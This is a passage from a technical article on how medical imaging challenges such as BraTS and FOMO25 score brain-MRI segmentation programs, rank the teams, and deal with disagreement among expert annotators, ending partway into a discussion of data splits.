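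Lesion-wise scoring can change the scores considerably. *Pre- and Post-Treatment Glioma Segmentation with the Medical Imaging Segmentation Toolkit* (Celaya, Netherton and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of score for the same predictions. With lesion-wise scoring, Dice for the whole tumour fell from 0.922 to 0.866 and HD95 rose from 5.9 mm to 23.2 mm. A 374 mm penalty on one lesion in twenty is enough to add 19 mm to the average, so a lesion-wise HD95 of 23 mm does not mean that the program's edges are typically 23 mm off.

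*Evaluation of deep learning-based methods for automatic detection and segmentation*, a study of brain metastases outside the challenge, reports a lesion-wise HD95 of 1.8 mm for nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation program that configures itself to the data. A figure that low implies that the study applied no such penalty to missed lesions. The program with the best Dice per patient in that study (0.745) fell very slightly behind nnU-Net when scored per lesion, at 0.616 against 0.620.

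### What teams do with a lesion-wise score

When a small lesion counts as much as a large one, deleting a real lesion of any size lowers the score sharply. *Pre- and Post-Treatment Brain Metastases Segmentation Using nnU-Net with Post-Processing* gives the example of a reference lesion of 200 voxels. A program that marks 80 of them scores 0.57, and one that marks 160 scores 0.89. Marking all 200 plus 40 wrong ones still scores 0.91, but deleting the lesion scores 0. The safest policy is therefore to draw generously around anything that is probably a real lesion.

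Even so, the same team gained most from deleting things. Its clean-up step removed very small candidates and patches of swelling that were not attached to a tumour. In tests on the training cases, where a model that had not seen the case made each prediction, the average lesion-wise Dice rose from 0.555 to 0.619. The team paid for this in small lesions. In the 2026 task the organisers score those below 27 mm³ (a ball less than 4 mm across) separately with F1, which is the Dice formula applied to numbers of lesions instead of voxels:

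F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For small enhancing lesions, F1 fell from 0.360 to 0.277, so a patient with several tiny metastases might be better off with the version with the lower average Dice.

Islam and Tabassum (2026), in *Brain Metastases Segmentation for BraTS 2026 Task 1*, found a much larger conflict between the two scores. They compared Primus, a transformer (a network that first divides the image into blocks), with ResEncL, a large version of nnU-Net. Primus had the better lesion-wise Dice for enhancing tumour, 0.710 against 0.693, but its F1 on small lesions was 0.052, against 0.452 for ResEncL. Averaging the two programs' probabilities gave an F1 of only 0.064, because a lesion to which Primus assigned almost no probability usually stayed below the cut-off of 0.5.

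Islam and Tabassum suspect that the blocks are too coarse for the smallest lesions, which is plausible, but they did not test it. They also found that a routine smoothing step had lowered an earlier model's F1 to about 0.01 while its Dice score still looked reasonable, so even a lesion-wise Dice score can hide an almost complete failure on small lesions.

### When the reference is empty

Some patients have none of the tissue that the program is meant to mark. If the program correctly marks nothing, Dice is 0 / 0, which is undefined, and there are no surfaces for HD95 to measure, so the organisers have to choose a rule for scoring these cases.

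When a scan has no lesions, many challenges score an empty answer 1 and any other answer 0, so one stray voxel can lose the whole score. The average therefore depends heavily on how many lesion-free scans there are. This is presumably why the best average Dice score in AIMS-TBI 2025 was so much lower on scans with lesions than over all scans.

The scoring software for the 2026 metastasis task instead does not score a region that is absent from the reference. This matters most for the resection cavity, which only about one patient in eight has. A program can mark a cavity in a patient who never had surgery without lowering its Dice score for cavities. *Pre- and Post-Treatment Brain Metastases Segmentation Using nnU-Net with Post-Processing* shows an example of this error, which the team's post-processing failed to remove.

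Skipping also leaves very few cases. In *Region-Wise Logit Fusion and Utility-Gated Refinement for Brain Metastasis Segmentation*, the Dice score for cavities comes from 22 of the 179 validation patients, and the F1 for small cavities comes from six. The program found none of the small cavities, so that F1 is zero. It makes up a quarter of the team's overall small-lesion F1 of 0.354, which is a plain average over four regions. The average over the three tumour regions alone would be 0.47.

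### BraTS-METS 2025

The metastasis task that these teams entered uses data from the 2025 edition, which Maleki, Amiruddin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Analysis of the MICCAI Brain Tumor Segmentation - Metastases (BraTS-METS) 2025 Lighthouse Challenge*. The 1,778 cases are split into 1,296 for training, 179 for validation and 303 for testing. The organisers included scans taken after treatment for the first time, 732 in all.

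Three versions of nnU-Net, each trained on a different collection, drafted most of the reference outlines, and the organisers merged the drafts. Medical students and neuroradiologists corrected the merged outlines, and a pool of 52 neuroradiologists reviewed the students' work. After a technical check, a second neuroradiologist reviewed each case and a senior one finalised it.

However, this five-step procedure did not cover the largest contribution, which came from the University of California, San Diego. The university supplied 950 cases, more than half of the total, including 213 of the 303 test cases. A single neuroradiologist annotated them, so a team's test score largely measures its agreement with that one person.

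The paper describes the design of the challenge and contains no team scores. The best available figures by region are those of the 2023 winner on the hidden test set and those of 2026 entries on the validation cases:

| Region (lesion-wise Dice) | 2023 winner, 59 test cases | *Region-Wise Logit Fusion*, 2026 | *nnU-Net with Post-Processing*, 2026 | Islam and Tabassum, Primus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
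| Enhancing tumour | 0.60 | 0.753 | 0.733 | 0.710 |
| Tumour core | 0.65 | 0.775 | 0.751 | 0.742 |
| Whole tumour | 0.62 | 0.732 | 0.713 | 0.683 |
| Resection cavity | not a category | 0.588 | 0.549 | 0.531 |

Programs have probably improved since 2023, but the table can't show by how much. The patients differ, the organisers have changed the scoring rules, and the 2026 teams could adjust their programs to the validation scores.

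Small lesions remain the main difficulty. In 2023 every team did worse as lesions got smaller, particularly below 100 mm³ (a sphere just under 6 mm across). The winner detected 76% of enhancing lesions overall. *Stratified assessment of an FDA-cleared deep learning algorithm* reports the same pattern in a commercial program, which found 99% of metastases at least 10 mm wide and 94% of those between 5 and 7.5 mm. It found 89% overall, so it must have missed a much larger share of those below 5 mm.

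### Who draws the reference, and how far experts disagree

The reference annotations are also least reliable for small lesions. MRI can now reveal metastases of 1 or 2 mm, but readers' measurements vary widely below 5 mm. Moawad and colleagues note that, for this reason, the consensus criteria for clinical trials still count a lesion as measurable only if it is at least 10 mm wide. When the organisers added an existing collection from Yale to the challenge, they often found small lesions that the earlier annotators had missed.

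In *When Experts Disagree*, a study of blood vessels in the brain, Geshvadi (2025) calls manual outlines "pseudo ground truth", partly because the same person may draw a boundary differently on another day.

For the first BraTS editions, Menze, Jakab and colleagues reported in *The Multimodal Brain Tumor Image Segmentation Benchmark* (2015) that human raters reached Dice scores of 0.74 to 0.85 with one another, depending on the part of the tumour. Those scores are for gliomas, which are usually large, and disagreement can take another form with small lesions. In *TriALS* (2026), a challenge on liver lesions in CT scans, two readers had an average Dice of 0.742 with a standard deviation of 0.443. If every score were either 0 or 1, the same average would give a standard deviation of 0.44. The readers either drew nearly the same outline or disagreed about whether a lesion was there at all, so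 very few patients had a score near the average.

If several outlines exist, organisers usually merge them into one. The main methods are:

- **Majority vote:** a voxel belongs to the lesion if more than half of the readers marked it. A small lesion that only one of three readers saw disappears.
- **Minority vote:** in BraTS-METS, a voxel counts if any of the outlines contains it. This keeps small lesions, along with everybody's false alarms.
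- **STAPLE:** an algorithm estimates how reliable each reader is from their agreement with a provisional outline, recalculates the outline with the more reliable readers weighted more heavily, and repeats until the result settles. If two readers share a mistake, it may treat the third, who is right, as the unreliable one.

The BraTS-METS organisers used these methods on the drafts from the three programs, before anyone corrected them. They chose the minority vote for enhancing tumour, to avoid losing small metastases, and STAPLE for the surrounding swelling. The drafts still missed many small lesions, which neuroradiologists had to add by hand.

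Starting from a draft saves much work, but it may bias the reference. An annotator who corrects an existing outline will probably leave a doubtful edge where it is, and since the drafts came from nnU-Net, entries built on nnU-Net could gain a small advantage. To measure this bias, the 2025 organisers had two neuroradiologists each annotate the same 75 additional test cases four times, at least a week apart. Of the eight outlines for each case, four started from a blank scan and four from an nnU-Net draft. Comparing them should show how much the readers differ from each other, how much each differs from their own earlier work, and how much the draft affects the outline. Maleki and colleagues do not report the results. The *MICCAI 2025 Lighthouse Challenge* plan extends the use of several independent readers to other BraTS tasks, so that the organisers can judge programs against the level of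 disagreement between experts.

### Why a program cannot beat its own reference

Organisers sometimes report that a program agrees with the reference better than clinicians agree with one another. This does not show that the program is better than the clinicians, because it was trained on hundreds of outlines drawn under the same instructions as the reference, often by the same people, and may reproduce their habits. A second clinician who draws the edge a millimetre further out scores lower even if that edge is closer to the truth.

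The scoring also cannot show that a program is better than the reference. If the reference is wrong and the program is right, the program loses points. Moawad and colleagues cite research on metastases that doctors missed on a first scan and found on a later one, though they were often visible in the first scan on a second look. A program that had marked such a lesion on the first scan would have lost points for a false positive.

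To show that a program is better than its annotators, researchers need evidence from another source. A later scan can show whether a suspicious spot grew, and tissue from surgery can sometimes show what it was. A larger panel of experts can also help, though it only replaces one judgement with a more careful one.

### Scoring against uncertain labels

Classification tasks have the same problem in a simpler form. There are two common scores. The AUROC, by which the organisers ranked the MGMT entries, is:

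AUROC = (number of pairs in which the positive case has the higher score) / (number of positive cases × number of negative cases)

Ties count as half. Because only the order matters, a program could halve all its probabilities and keep the same AUROC, even if it now told a patient with a 90% risk that the risk was 45%. Log loss does depend on the probabilities themselves:

log loss = −(average over all cases of the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer)

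Log loss depends on the probability a program gives to the correct answer, and lower is better. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. A few confident mistakes can therefore outweigh many good answers, which matters in competitions decided by log loss, such as the DaT Parkinson's Challenge. If a label is wrong, a program that was confidently right receives the same large penalty as one that was confidently wrong.

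Both formulas require a definite yes or no for each case. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, argue that this throws information away, since a scan that six out of ten experts call positive gets the same label as one on which all ten agree. They score programs against the share of experts instead. In their "soft" AUROC, the first scan counts as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one:

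soft AUROC = (sum, over all pairs in which case j has a higher score than case i, of pⱼ × (1 − pᵢ)) / (n⁺ × n⁻)

Here p is the share of experts who call a case positive, n⁺ is the sum of these shares and n⁻ is the sum of the remainders. Suppose nine out of ten experts call one scan positive and four out of ten call another positive. A program that ranks the first scan higher has an ordinary AUROC of 1. Its soft AUROC is 0.9 × 0.6 / (1.3 × 0.7), or 0.59, which is the highest possible for these scans. Soft scores are therefore usually lower than ordinary ones, and are informative only for comparing programs.

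Lionetti and colleagues tried the soft score on photographs of skin lesions rated by groups of students, and on two collections of chest X-rays, one with three expert readings per image and the other with eight. They compared four standard neural networks on 13 tasks. Switching to the soft score changed which network ranked best in four tasks for AUROC and in five for average precision, another score based on the order of cases.

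They also rescored ten entries from a public chest X-ray leaderboard on five findings. The top entry changed for two findings when ranked by AUROC and for three when ranked by average precision. For an enlarged heart, the entry that had the best AUROC dropped to sixth place.

Many of the programs were almost tied, so these changes are less dramatic than they look. For an enlarged heart, the programs in first and sixth place had soft scores of 0.836 and 0.832, a gap that another set of patients could easily reverse. The results show that how a challenge treats disagreement between experts can decide a close contest, as Maier-Hein and colleagues found in 2018 for the choice of annotator. They don't show that the program with the best soft score is the better program. Some evidence suggests that soft scores give steadier rankings. When Lionetti and colleagues repeatedly resampled the expert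 readings, rankings by soft average precision were significantly more stable in eight of nine tasks, though soft AUROC had a clear advantage in only three. None of the data came from brain scans, and organisers can use the method only if they keep the individual readings.

### Do the scores track clinical value?

The most direct way to test the scores is to ask experts to judge the outlines. Kofler, Ezhov and colleagues did this for gliomas in *Are we using appropriate segmentation metrics?* (2023) and found that Dice and other standard scores correlated only moderately with the experts' ratings of quality. The mismatch was especially large for enhancing tumour, one of the parts that matter most clinically. The experts also consistently rated the computer's outlines above the human-made reference. This suggests that some departures from the reference are not errors, although an outline can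 look convincing and still be in the wrong place.

A result with a low Dice score can also be useful. In *A multi-task segFormer framework for lesion segmentation and cerebral palsy classification*, a study of brain injury in infants, the average Dice was 0.25 for small lesions and about 0.47 for larger ones. Clinicians who assessed 49 randomly chosen cases judged that the program had located the lesion correctly in 42. That may be good enough for a doctor who wants to know where to look, but it would not be for planning radiation.

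*Metrics Reloaded* (2024), the field's main guide to choosing scores, starts from this dependence on purpose. In it, Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues set out recommendations that a large international panel had agreed through repeated rounds of questionnaires. Organisers first describe how small the structures are, whether the number of lesions matters, how uncertain the reference is and whether it can be empty. Those answers determine which scores are suitable. For a single large structure, the guide generally recommends one score for overlap and one for the boundary. If a patient can have many separate lesions, it recommends scoring detection and outlining lesion by lesion.

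BraTS-METS 2025 cites the same group's recommendations for its choice of Dice, NSD, sensitivity, specificity and precision. Specificity, the share of healthy tissue that a program leaves unmarked, is an odd choice if it is calculated by voxel, because a brain has well over a million voxels of one cubic millimetre and a program that wrongly marked 10,000 of them would still score about 99%. Later work has dealt with problems that choosing the right score does not solve, such as the discrepancies between software tools described in *MeshMetrics* and the loss of expert opinions described by Lionetti and colleagues.

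Even a well-chosen score may not measure what a doctor needs to know. After treating a metastasis, doctors want to know whether it is growing, and Maleki and colleagues cite a study that counted a 30% increase in volume as progression. Suppose a tumour has not changed between two scans, and a program outlines it perfectly on the first but draws an outline on the second that contains the whole tumour and is 30% too large by volume. The second outline's Dice score is 2 / 2.3, or 0.87. Most readers of a leaderboard would consider that a good result, yet the tumour would appear to have grown. Another program could draw both outlines 30% too large, score 0.87 on each, and correctly show no change.

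## How are scores turned into a ranking?

Scoring produces a large table of numbers. In BraTS 2020, every team received a Dice score and an HD95 for each of three tumour regions in each of 166 patients. To name a winner, the organisers must reduce this table to a single ranking. They can do this in several sensible ways, which can produce different winners.

Ranking methods used to vary widely. Of the 549 tasks that Maier-Hein and colleagues found in challenges held up to 2016, only 38% had a final ranking, and more than half of those rankings used a single metric. Organisers who combined several metrics used ten different methods, and in 8% of such tasks they did not report which one they used.

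### Averages, ranks and significance tests

The most common method is aggregate-then-rank, according to Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2019), in *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*. The organisers average each team's scores over all test cases and then rank the averages. In rank-then-aggregate, they rank the teams on each case separately and then average each team's ranks. An invented example with two teams and three patients shows how the results can differ:

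| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Average Dice | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 0.90 (1st) | 0.90 (1st) | 0.20 (2nd) | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Team B | 0.88 (2nd) | 0.88 (2nd) | 0.80 (1st) | 0.85 | 1.67 |

Suppose team A scores slightly better than team B on most patients but fails badly on one. Team B wins on average score because the size of that failure pulls down team A's average, but team A wins on average rank because the failure counts as only one loss.

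Ranking case by case requires a score for each case. It therefore doesn't work with AUROC, which has no value for a single patient.

Organisers can also rank teams by how many rivals they beat in a significance test. ReMIND2Reg, a 2025 challenge, used this method for aligning an MRI scan from before brain surgery with an ultrasound scan from after the removal of the tumour. Experts had marked matching landmarks in both scans, and a program's error is the distance by which it misplaces them. Dorent, Rigolo and colleagues (2025), in *The Brain Resection Multimodal Image Registration (ReMIND2Reg) 2025 Challenge*, set out the following steps:

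1. Draw four landmarks at random from each of the ten test cases, because some cases have 16 landmarks and others only four.
2. Compare every pair of programs with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one program's errors are consistently smaller than the other's. A program earns a win for each rival that it beats at the 5% significance level.
3. Rescale the number of wins to lie between 0.1 and 1.
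4. Repeat the comparison for a measure of the largest errors, and combine the two results by taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product).
5. Do all this for 100 random draws of landmarks and average the results.

The minimum of 0.1 presumably prevents a program with no wins on one measure from scoring zero overall.

Under significance ranking, a team gains nothing from a lead that could easily be luck. But with few test cases, hardly any lead is significant. Wiesenfarth and colleagues tried this method on a task with 19 programs and ten test cases, using the bootstrap, or repeatedly redrawing the test cases at random with replacement. In at least 13 of 1,000 redraws, all 19 programs shared first place.

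If the metrics have different units, organisers can instead convert each one to a common scale and average the results:

normalised score = (score − value that counts as 0) / (value that counts as 1 − value that counts as 0)

UNICORN, a challenge with 20 tasks on radiology images, microscope slides and medical text, ranks teams by an average of this kind. A team that skips a task gets the worst possible score for it. UNICORN Challenge's *Challenge results* put MEVIS first with 0.456 and AIMHI-MEDAI second with 0.447. MEVIS was not among the top three on text, but its large lead on images made up for that. The third-placed team scored 0.273, well below the organisers' own baseline of 0.378.

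### The BraTS rule

BraTS ranks first and averages afterwards. Baid and colleagues describe the rule for 2017 to 2020. For each patient, the organisers rank all the teams six times, once for each combination of three regions and two metrics. They then calculate:

cumulative rank = (sum of a team's six ranks on one patient) / 6

final ranking score = (sum of the team's cumulative ranks) / (number of patients)

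A team that came 3rd, 1st and 2nd on Dice and 5th, 1st and 3rd on HD95 would have a cumulative rank of 15 / 6 = 2.5 for that patient. In 2020 each team received 166 × 3 × 2 = 996 ranks, and the lowest final score won.

The organisers also run a permutation test on every pair of teams. If two teams were equally good, their cumulative ranks on any given patient would be interchangeable. The organisers therefore shuffle the two teams' ranks at random within each patient and recalculate the difference between their final scores, repeating this 100,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a larger difference than the real one, so if 2,000 of them do, p is 0.02.

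Organisers also need a rule for ties. *CrossMoDA 2021 challenge* (2022) describes a competition on outlining a tumour of the nerve for hearing and balance. The competition uses the BraTS ranking method and gives tied teams the best of the places they share. Under that rule, if ten of fifteen teams correctly mark nothing in a patient without a tumour, all ten rank first and the other five rank eleventh.

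The ranking procedure varies between BraTS tasks, however. In 2023 the task on children's tumours kept the case-by-case rule, with lesion-wise scores, and *BraTS-PEDs* (2024) counts 24 × 3 × 2 = 144 ranks per team. *Analysis of the BraTS 2023 Intracranial Meningioma Segmentation Challenge* (2024) describes a different rule for the meningioma task. The organisers first worked out each team's overall result for every region and metric, then ranked the teams on each of those six results and averaged the six ranks. A team with ranks of 3, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 4 scored 17 / 6 = 2.83.

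The difference matters most when a program fails completely on one patient. That patient can put the team last in at most six of 144 rankings under the children's rule. Under the meningioma rule, the 374 mm penalty for a missed lesion is included in the team's average and can move the team down several places for a whole metric.

The metrics have changed too. For gliomas in 2025, the organisers still ranked teams case by case, but *A Simple yet Effective Framework for Pre-treatment and Post-treatment Glioma Segmentation* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used lesion-wise Dice and NSD on six regions. For the 2026 task on generalising across tumour types, the organisers again announced Dice and NSD, but *Assessing nnU-Net Generalization across Brain Tumor Populations in BraTS-GoAT 2026* (Kirscher, 2026) points out that they gave the NSD tolerance as 1 without a unit. The inpainting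 task has no outlines to compare, so its organisers rank teams case by case on three measures of how closely the filled-in tissue resembles the original, according to *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge* (2023).

### How FOMO2JOMO won FOMO25

FOMO25 was a 2025 challenge in which teams adapted pretrained brain-MRI models to three tasks: detecting infarcts, outlining meningiomas and estimating a person's age. A team's task rank was its AUROC rank for infarcts, the average of its Dice and NSD ranks for meningiomas, and the average of its correlation and mean-error ranks for age. The organisers then averaged the three task ranks.

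The table shows the Method Track, in which every team had to use the same pretraining data. The ranks and scores come from *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026). The last column, newly calculated from those ranks, shows what would have happened if MIPLAB, the fifth-placed team, had not entered.

| Team | Infarct rank (AUROC) | Meningioma rank (Dice) | Age rank (mean error, years) | Mean rank | Mean rank without MIPLAB |
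|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOMO2JOMO | 2 (0.782) | 4 (0.095) | 1 (10.96) | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Dolphins_creators | 6 (0.684) | 1 (0.261) | 6 (12.67) | 4.33 | 4.00 |
| MaastrichtU-CDS | 5 (0.688) | 2.5 (0.181) | 6.5 (16.17) | 4.67 | 4.33 |
| TUKE | 4 (0.750) | 7 (0.046) | 3.5 (11.96) | 4.83 | 4.17 |
| MIPLAB | 9 (0.473) | 5 (0.065) | 2 (11.48) | 5.33 | – |
| DKFZ_MIC | 8 (0.569) | 2.5 (0.171) | 6 (13.31) | 5.50 | 5.17 |
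| prenuvo | 7 (0.649) | 6 (0.064) | 3.5 (12.53) | 5.50 | 4.83 |
| fomo25_brain | 3 (0.760) | 8 (0.006) | 7.5 (14.85) | 6.17 | 5.50 |
| ashash | 1 (0.789) | 9.5 (0.003) | 9 (17.62) | 6.50 | 5.83 |
| biopet | 10 (0.440) | 9.5 (0.005) | 10 (18.21) | 9.83 | 8.83 |

FOMO2JOMO clearly won overall, although its outlines of meningiomas barely overlapped with the reference. Its Dice score of 0.095 still placed fourth for meningiomas because most teams scored lower. The best program for infarcts, from ashash, came ninth overall, so the overall ranking would be little help to a hospital that wanted only an infarct detector.

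The ranks also don't show how far apart the teams were. On infarcts, ashash beat FOMO2JOMO by 0.007 and placed one rank higher. On meningiomas, Dolphins_creators beat the next-best Dice score by 0.080, more than ten times as much, but also placed only one rank higher on that metric. Three programs with Dice scores of 0.006, 0.005 and 0.003 took different places on Dice, though all three had essentially failed.

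Munk and colleagues recommend reading the leaderboard as tiers of teams whose results do not differ significantly. They write that a team could count as superior only if it did better on every task. Yet FOMO2JOMO is alone in the top tier, even though Dolphins_creators beat it on meningiomas. This may be because the tests were two-sided, so a significant difference counted whichever team was ahead.

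### When a third team changes the order of two others

MaastrichtU-CDS came third with a mean rank of 4.67, just ahead of TUKE with 4.83. If MIPLAB were removed from the ranking, TUKE's task ranks would be 4, 6 and 2.5, averaging 4.17, and those of MaastrichtU-CDS would be 5, 2.5 and 5.5, averaging 4.33. TUKE would then come third, even though neither team's scores had changed.

The swap happens because MIPLAB finished between MaastrichtU-CDS and TUKE on meningiomas. Removing MIPLAB cuts MaastrichtU-CDS's lead over TUKE on that task from 4.5 places to 3.5. On the other two tasks, MIPLAB finished either ahead of both teams or behind both, so removing it doesn't change the gap between them.

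A ranking satisfies *independence of irrelevant alternatives* if the order of any two competitors depends only on how those two performed. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) measures violations on leaderboards for language models. The procedure starts with two randomly chosen models, adds others one at a time, and counts how often an addition changes the order of the models already ranked.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) applies voting theory to benchmarks, treating data sets as voters and programs as candidates. Averaging ranks corresponds to the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. With ten candidates, a voter's first choice gets nine points, the second eight, and the last none. Averaging ranks also produces the same order as the mean win rate, which is the average share of rivals that a program beats. FOMO2JOMO's mean rank of 2.33 means that it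 beat 85% of the other teams on average.

The obvious way to satisfy independence is to compare teams two at a time and see who wins more tasks. But on the FOMO25 results this leads to a circle:

- TUKE beats MaastrichtU-CDS on infarcts and age.
- MaastrichtU-CDS beats MIPLAB on infarcts and meningiomas.
- MIPLAB beats TUKE on meningiomas and age.

Each team beats one of the others and loses to the other, so head-to-head results can't put the three in order. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other rule can entirely avoid this kind of problem. With at least three candidates, no method that uses only the voters' rankings can always produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences and satisfy independence, unless a single voter decides everything.

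Averaging the scores themselves avoids Arrow's result because it uses the size of each lead, but it satisfies independence only if the organisers fix the scale in advance. Suppose the FOMO25 organisers had given the best entry on each metric a 1 and the worst a 0, averaged the metrics within each task, and then averaged the three tasks. On the published scores, Dolphins_creators would have won by 0.79 to 0.77 because of its lead on meningiomas. If biopet, the last-placed team, had dropped out, FOMO2JOMO would have won by 0.77 to 0.73. biopet's results had set the zero on four of the five metrics, which made Dolphins_creators' middling results for age and infarcts look better.

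A fixed scale removes this effect, but the ranking then depends on the scale chosen. If AUROC is scored from 0.5 to 1, and Dice, NSD and correlation from 0 to 1 (leaving out the error in years, which has no natural worst value), FOMO2JOMO wins and Dolphins_creators falls to fourth. Even the best Dice score, 0.261, adds little to a team's total on that scale. Organisers who normalise scores therefore also decide how much each task counts, even if they don't intend to.

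### Better averages, worse rank

In July 2025, Celaya and colleagues found that their average rank in BraTS got worse when their average scores improved. They were preparing their glioma entry with MIST, an open-source segmentation toolkit, and tested three ways of cleaning up its outlines on about 2,870 training cases, each segmented by a model that had not been trained on it. They then ranked the three cleaned-up versions and the original against one another under the BraTS rule, using ordinary Dice and HD95 on six regions.

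| Version | Dice, enhancing tumour | Dice, resection cavity | Average rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove small patches of cavity | 0.805 | 0.844 | 2.470 |
| The same, keep only the largest cavity, and fill holes in the tumour | 0.805 | 0.840 | 2.475 |
| No clean-up | 0.805 | 0.823 | 2.492 |
| Relabel small patches of enhancing tumour and cavity as surrounding zone, then remove small patches of that zone | 0.823 | 0.844 | 2.563 |

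The last of the four versions had the worst average rank, even though its average Dice score was the best or equal best for every region. It also improved the average HD95 for enhancing tumour from 26.1 to 23.6 mm, though the average for the whole tumour got slightly worse.

Celaya and colleagues explain that relabelling greatly improved a few very bad cases but slightly worsened a larger number of others. Suppose that among 100 patients it raises the Dice score by 0.5 in five, lowers it by 0.01 in twenty and changes nothing in the rest. The average score rises by 0.023. But the new version scores higher than the original on five patients and lower on twenty, so its average rank is worse, at 1.575 against 1.425.

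The simplest clean-up had a better balance, improving the cavity's Dice score in 589 cases and worsening it in 207. But on the challenge's validation cases, where the team used lesion-wise scores, the original ranked slightly ahead of both clean-up methods the team tested (1.992 against 1.996 and 2.013). The team chose to submit the original.

This was a sensible reading of the test, but the test may have exaggerated how much relabelling lowers a rank. It compared four versions of the same predictions, so the slightest change in a score could move a version down one or more places. Scores from different teams' programs, which are compared in the challenge itself, usually differ by more. Losing 0.001 on a patient would often leave the rank there unchanged, while fixing a failed case could raise it several places. The cleaned-up version might therefore have ranked higher than the original in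 the real contest. An average rank from a team's own experiments is a poor guide to its rank against other competitors because ranks depend on which entries are compared, which is also why MIPLAB could affect the order of two other teams.

The MIST entry tied for third place. Qu and colleagues, who came second, say it used post-processing, which doesn't match the plan in the July paper. The MIST team may have changed the plan before the August deadline.

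### The 2015 challenges, ranked again

Maier-Hein and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure how much such choices matter. They asked the organisers of all 14 segmentation challenges held in 2015 for each program's scores on each test case, and 13 provided them. They excluded tasks with fewer than three programs or only one test case, and one task whose organisers had argued against using the Hausdorff distance, which left 56. They ranked the programs on one metric at a time, usually by each program's average score across the test cases, and then varied the choices one by one.

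Replacing the Hausdorff distance with HD95, which ignores the largest 5% of distances, changed some rankings radically. In one task, the program ranked last of ten moved to first. Using the median instead of the mean, or ranking teams on each case instead of on their averages, also changed the order, and in some tasks almost every team moved.

The rankings also depended on the annotator. Four tasks had separate outlines from two or more people, which allowed 13 comparisons between annotators. Changing the annotator changed the ranking in 15% of these comparisons with Dice, 46% with the Hausdorff distance and 62% with HD95. For the two distance metrics, the two rankings were sometimes almost unrelated. These percentages are based on little data, because ten of the 13 comparisons came from one task with five annotators.

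Maier-Hein and colleagues drew 1,000 bootstrap samples for each task to test how much the choice of patients affected the ranking. First place was stable in only 21% of tasks with Dice, 11% with the Hausdorff distance and 9% with HD95. "Stable" appears to mean that the winner came first in every sample, so even one loss in 1,000 would make first place unstable. With Dice, in the median task, 15% of the non-winning teams came first in at least 1% of the samples.

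Removing a single case sometimes changed the winner. In one task, two thirds of the losing teams could each have come first if the organisers had left out one particular patient. Test sets were small at the time, with a median of 20 cases across all tasks held up to 2016, so these figures do not apply directly to a test set with hundreds of patients.

The last experiment dealt with missing results. For 82% of tasks, the organisers had not explained what happened if a team submitted nothing for a case. If they left the case out of the average, a team could gain by withholding its failures. Maier-Hein and colleagues deleted every result with a Dice score below 0.5, assuming that a team could have spotted most of those by eye. A quarter of the 419 losing entries would then have come first. In 9% of tasks, every team could have won this way. Ranking case by case removes the incentive because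 a missing result receives last place. The FOMO25 organisers removed it by giving missing results the worst possible score.

The study also found that rankings were significantly more stable when organisers used the mean instead of the median, and when they averaged each program's scores before ranking instead of ranking case by case. Maier-Hein and colleagues therefore recommended aggregate-then-rank with the mean, while noting that ranking case by case handles missing results better. This stability is a little surprising, since a single very bad case can shift a mean sharply. One possible reason is that weak programs fail often enough to produce large gaps between the averages, whereas good programs swap places from patient to patient and end up with similar average ranks.

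Of 295 people in the field who answered a questionnaire for the study, 92% agreed that the design of challenges should improve.

### Why organisers still use ranks

Organisers use ranks mainly because their metrics have no common unit. They cannot add a Dice score of 0.8 to an HD95 of 12 mm without deciding how many millimetres count as much as 0.1 of Dice. Averaging ranks avoids that decision and limits the effect of outliers, such as the large HD95 penalty for a missed lesion. Wiesenfarth and colleagues describe a task with ten test cases in which ranking by average Dice gave a considerably different order from significance ranking, probably because of three unusual cases.

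Rankings based on ranks may also be harder to manipulate. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on illicitly to move a given language model to the top of the leaderboard. On a benchmark with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks when models were ranked by mean win rate, 13 by average score and 12 by head-to-head majorities. Medical challenges have far fewer competitors, so the gap could be smaller there.

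Using ranks avoids the decision about units, but it does not make the metrics equally important. Because the three BraTS tumour regions are nested, a wrongly drawn patch of enhancing tumour can lower a team's rank in all of them, on both metrics, while an error in the surrounding swelling affects only one region. Ranks can also place teams a whole position apart when their scores barely differ. *Beyond the LUMIR challenge* (2025), on a competition to align MRI scans of different brains, warns about this for its measure of how much of the brain a program folds over on itself, which is anatomically impossible. Several programs had values so close to zero that the differences between their ranks had little practical meaning.

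The 2018 result on stability is evidence against ranking case by case, but it isn't decisive, because it concerns rankings on a single metric and BraTS combines several. A ranking can also be stable without being right, as an alphabetical list of the teams would be.

The better choice depends on how doctors would use the program. If a radiologist checks every outline and redraws the rare failures, a program that is slightly better on most patients saves more work, so average rank is a reasonable way to choose one. If nobody checks the outlines, the harm from one missed tumour can outweigh the benefit of hundreds of slightly better outlines, so the ranking should give large failures their full weight.

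## How are patients divided into training, validation and test sets?

A ranking reflects only how the programs did on the test cases, however organisers calculate it. A program's average score on those cases estimates its average score on new cases drawn in the same way, as long as the program has learned nothing about the test cases beforehand. If every test case comes from one hospital, the estimate applies only to that hospital's patients, scanners and way of selecting cases.

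The tasks surveyed by Reinke and colleagues had medians of 288 training cases, 80 validation cases and 102 test cases. How informative a test score is depends on how the organisers assigned cases to these sets.

### What to keep together

A brain MRI scan consists of many slices, a patient may have several scans, and a hospital has many patients. Before dividing the data, organisers have to choose which of these units to keep whole. The larger the unit, the broader the claim that a good score can support:

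| Unit kept whole | What is new in the test set | Claim a good score supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice | Other slices of the same scans | The program can label more slices of scans it has partly seen | It works on a new scan |
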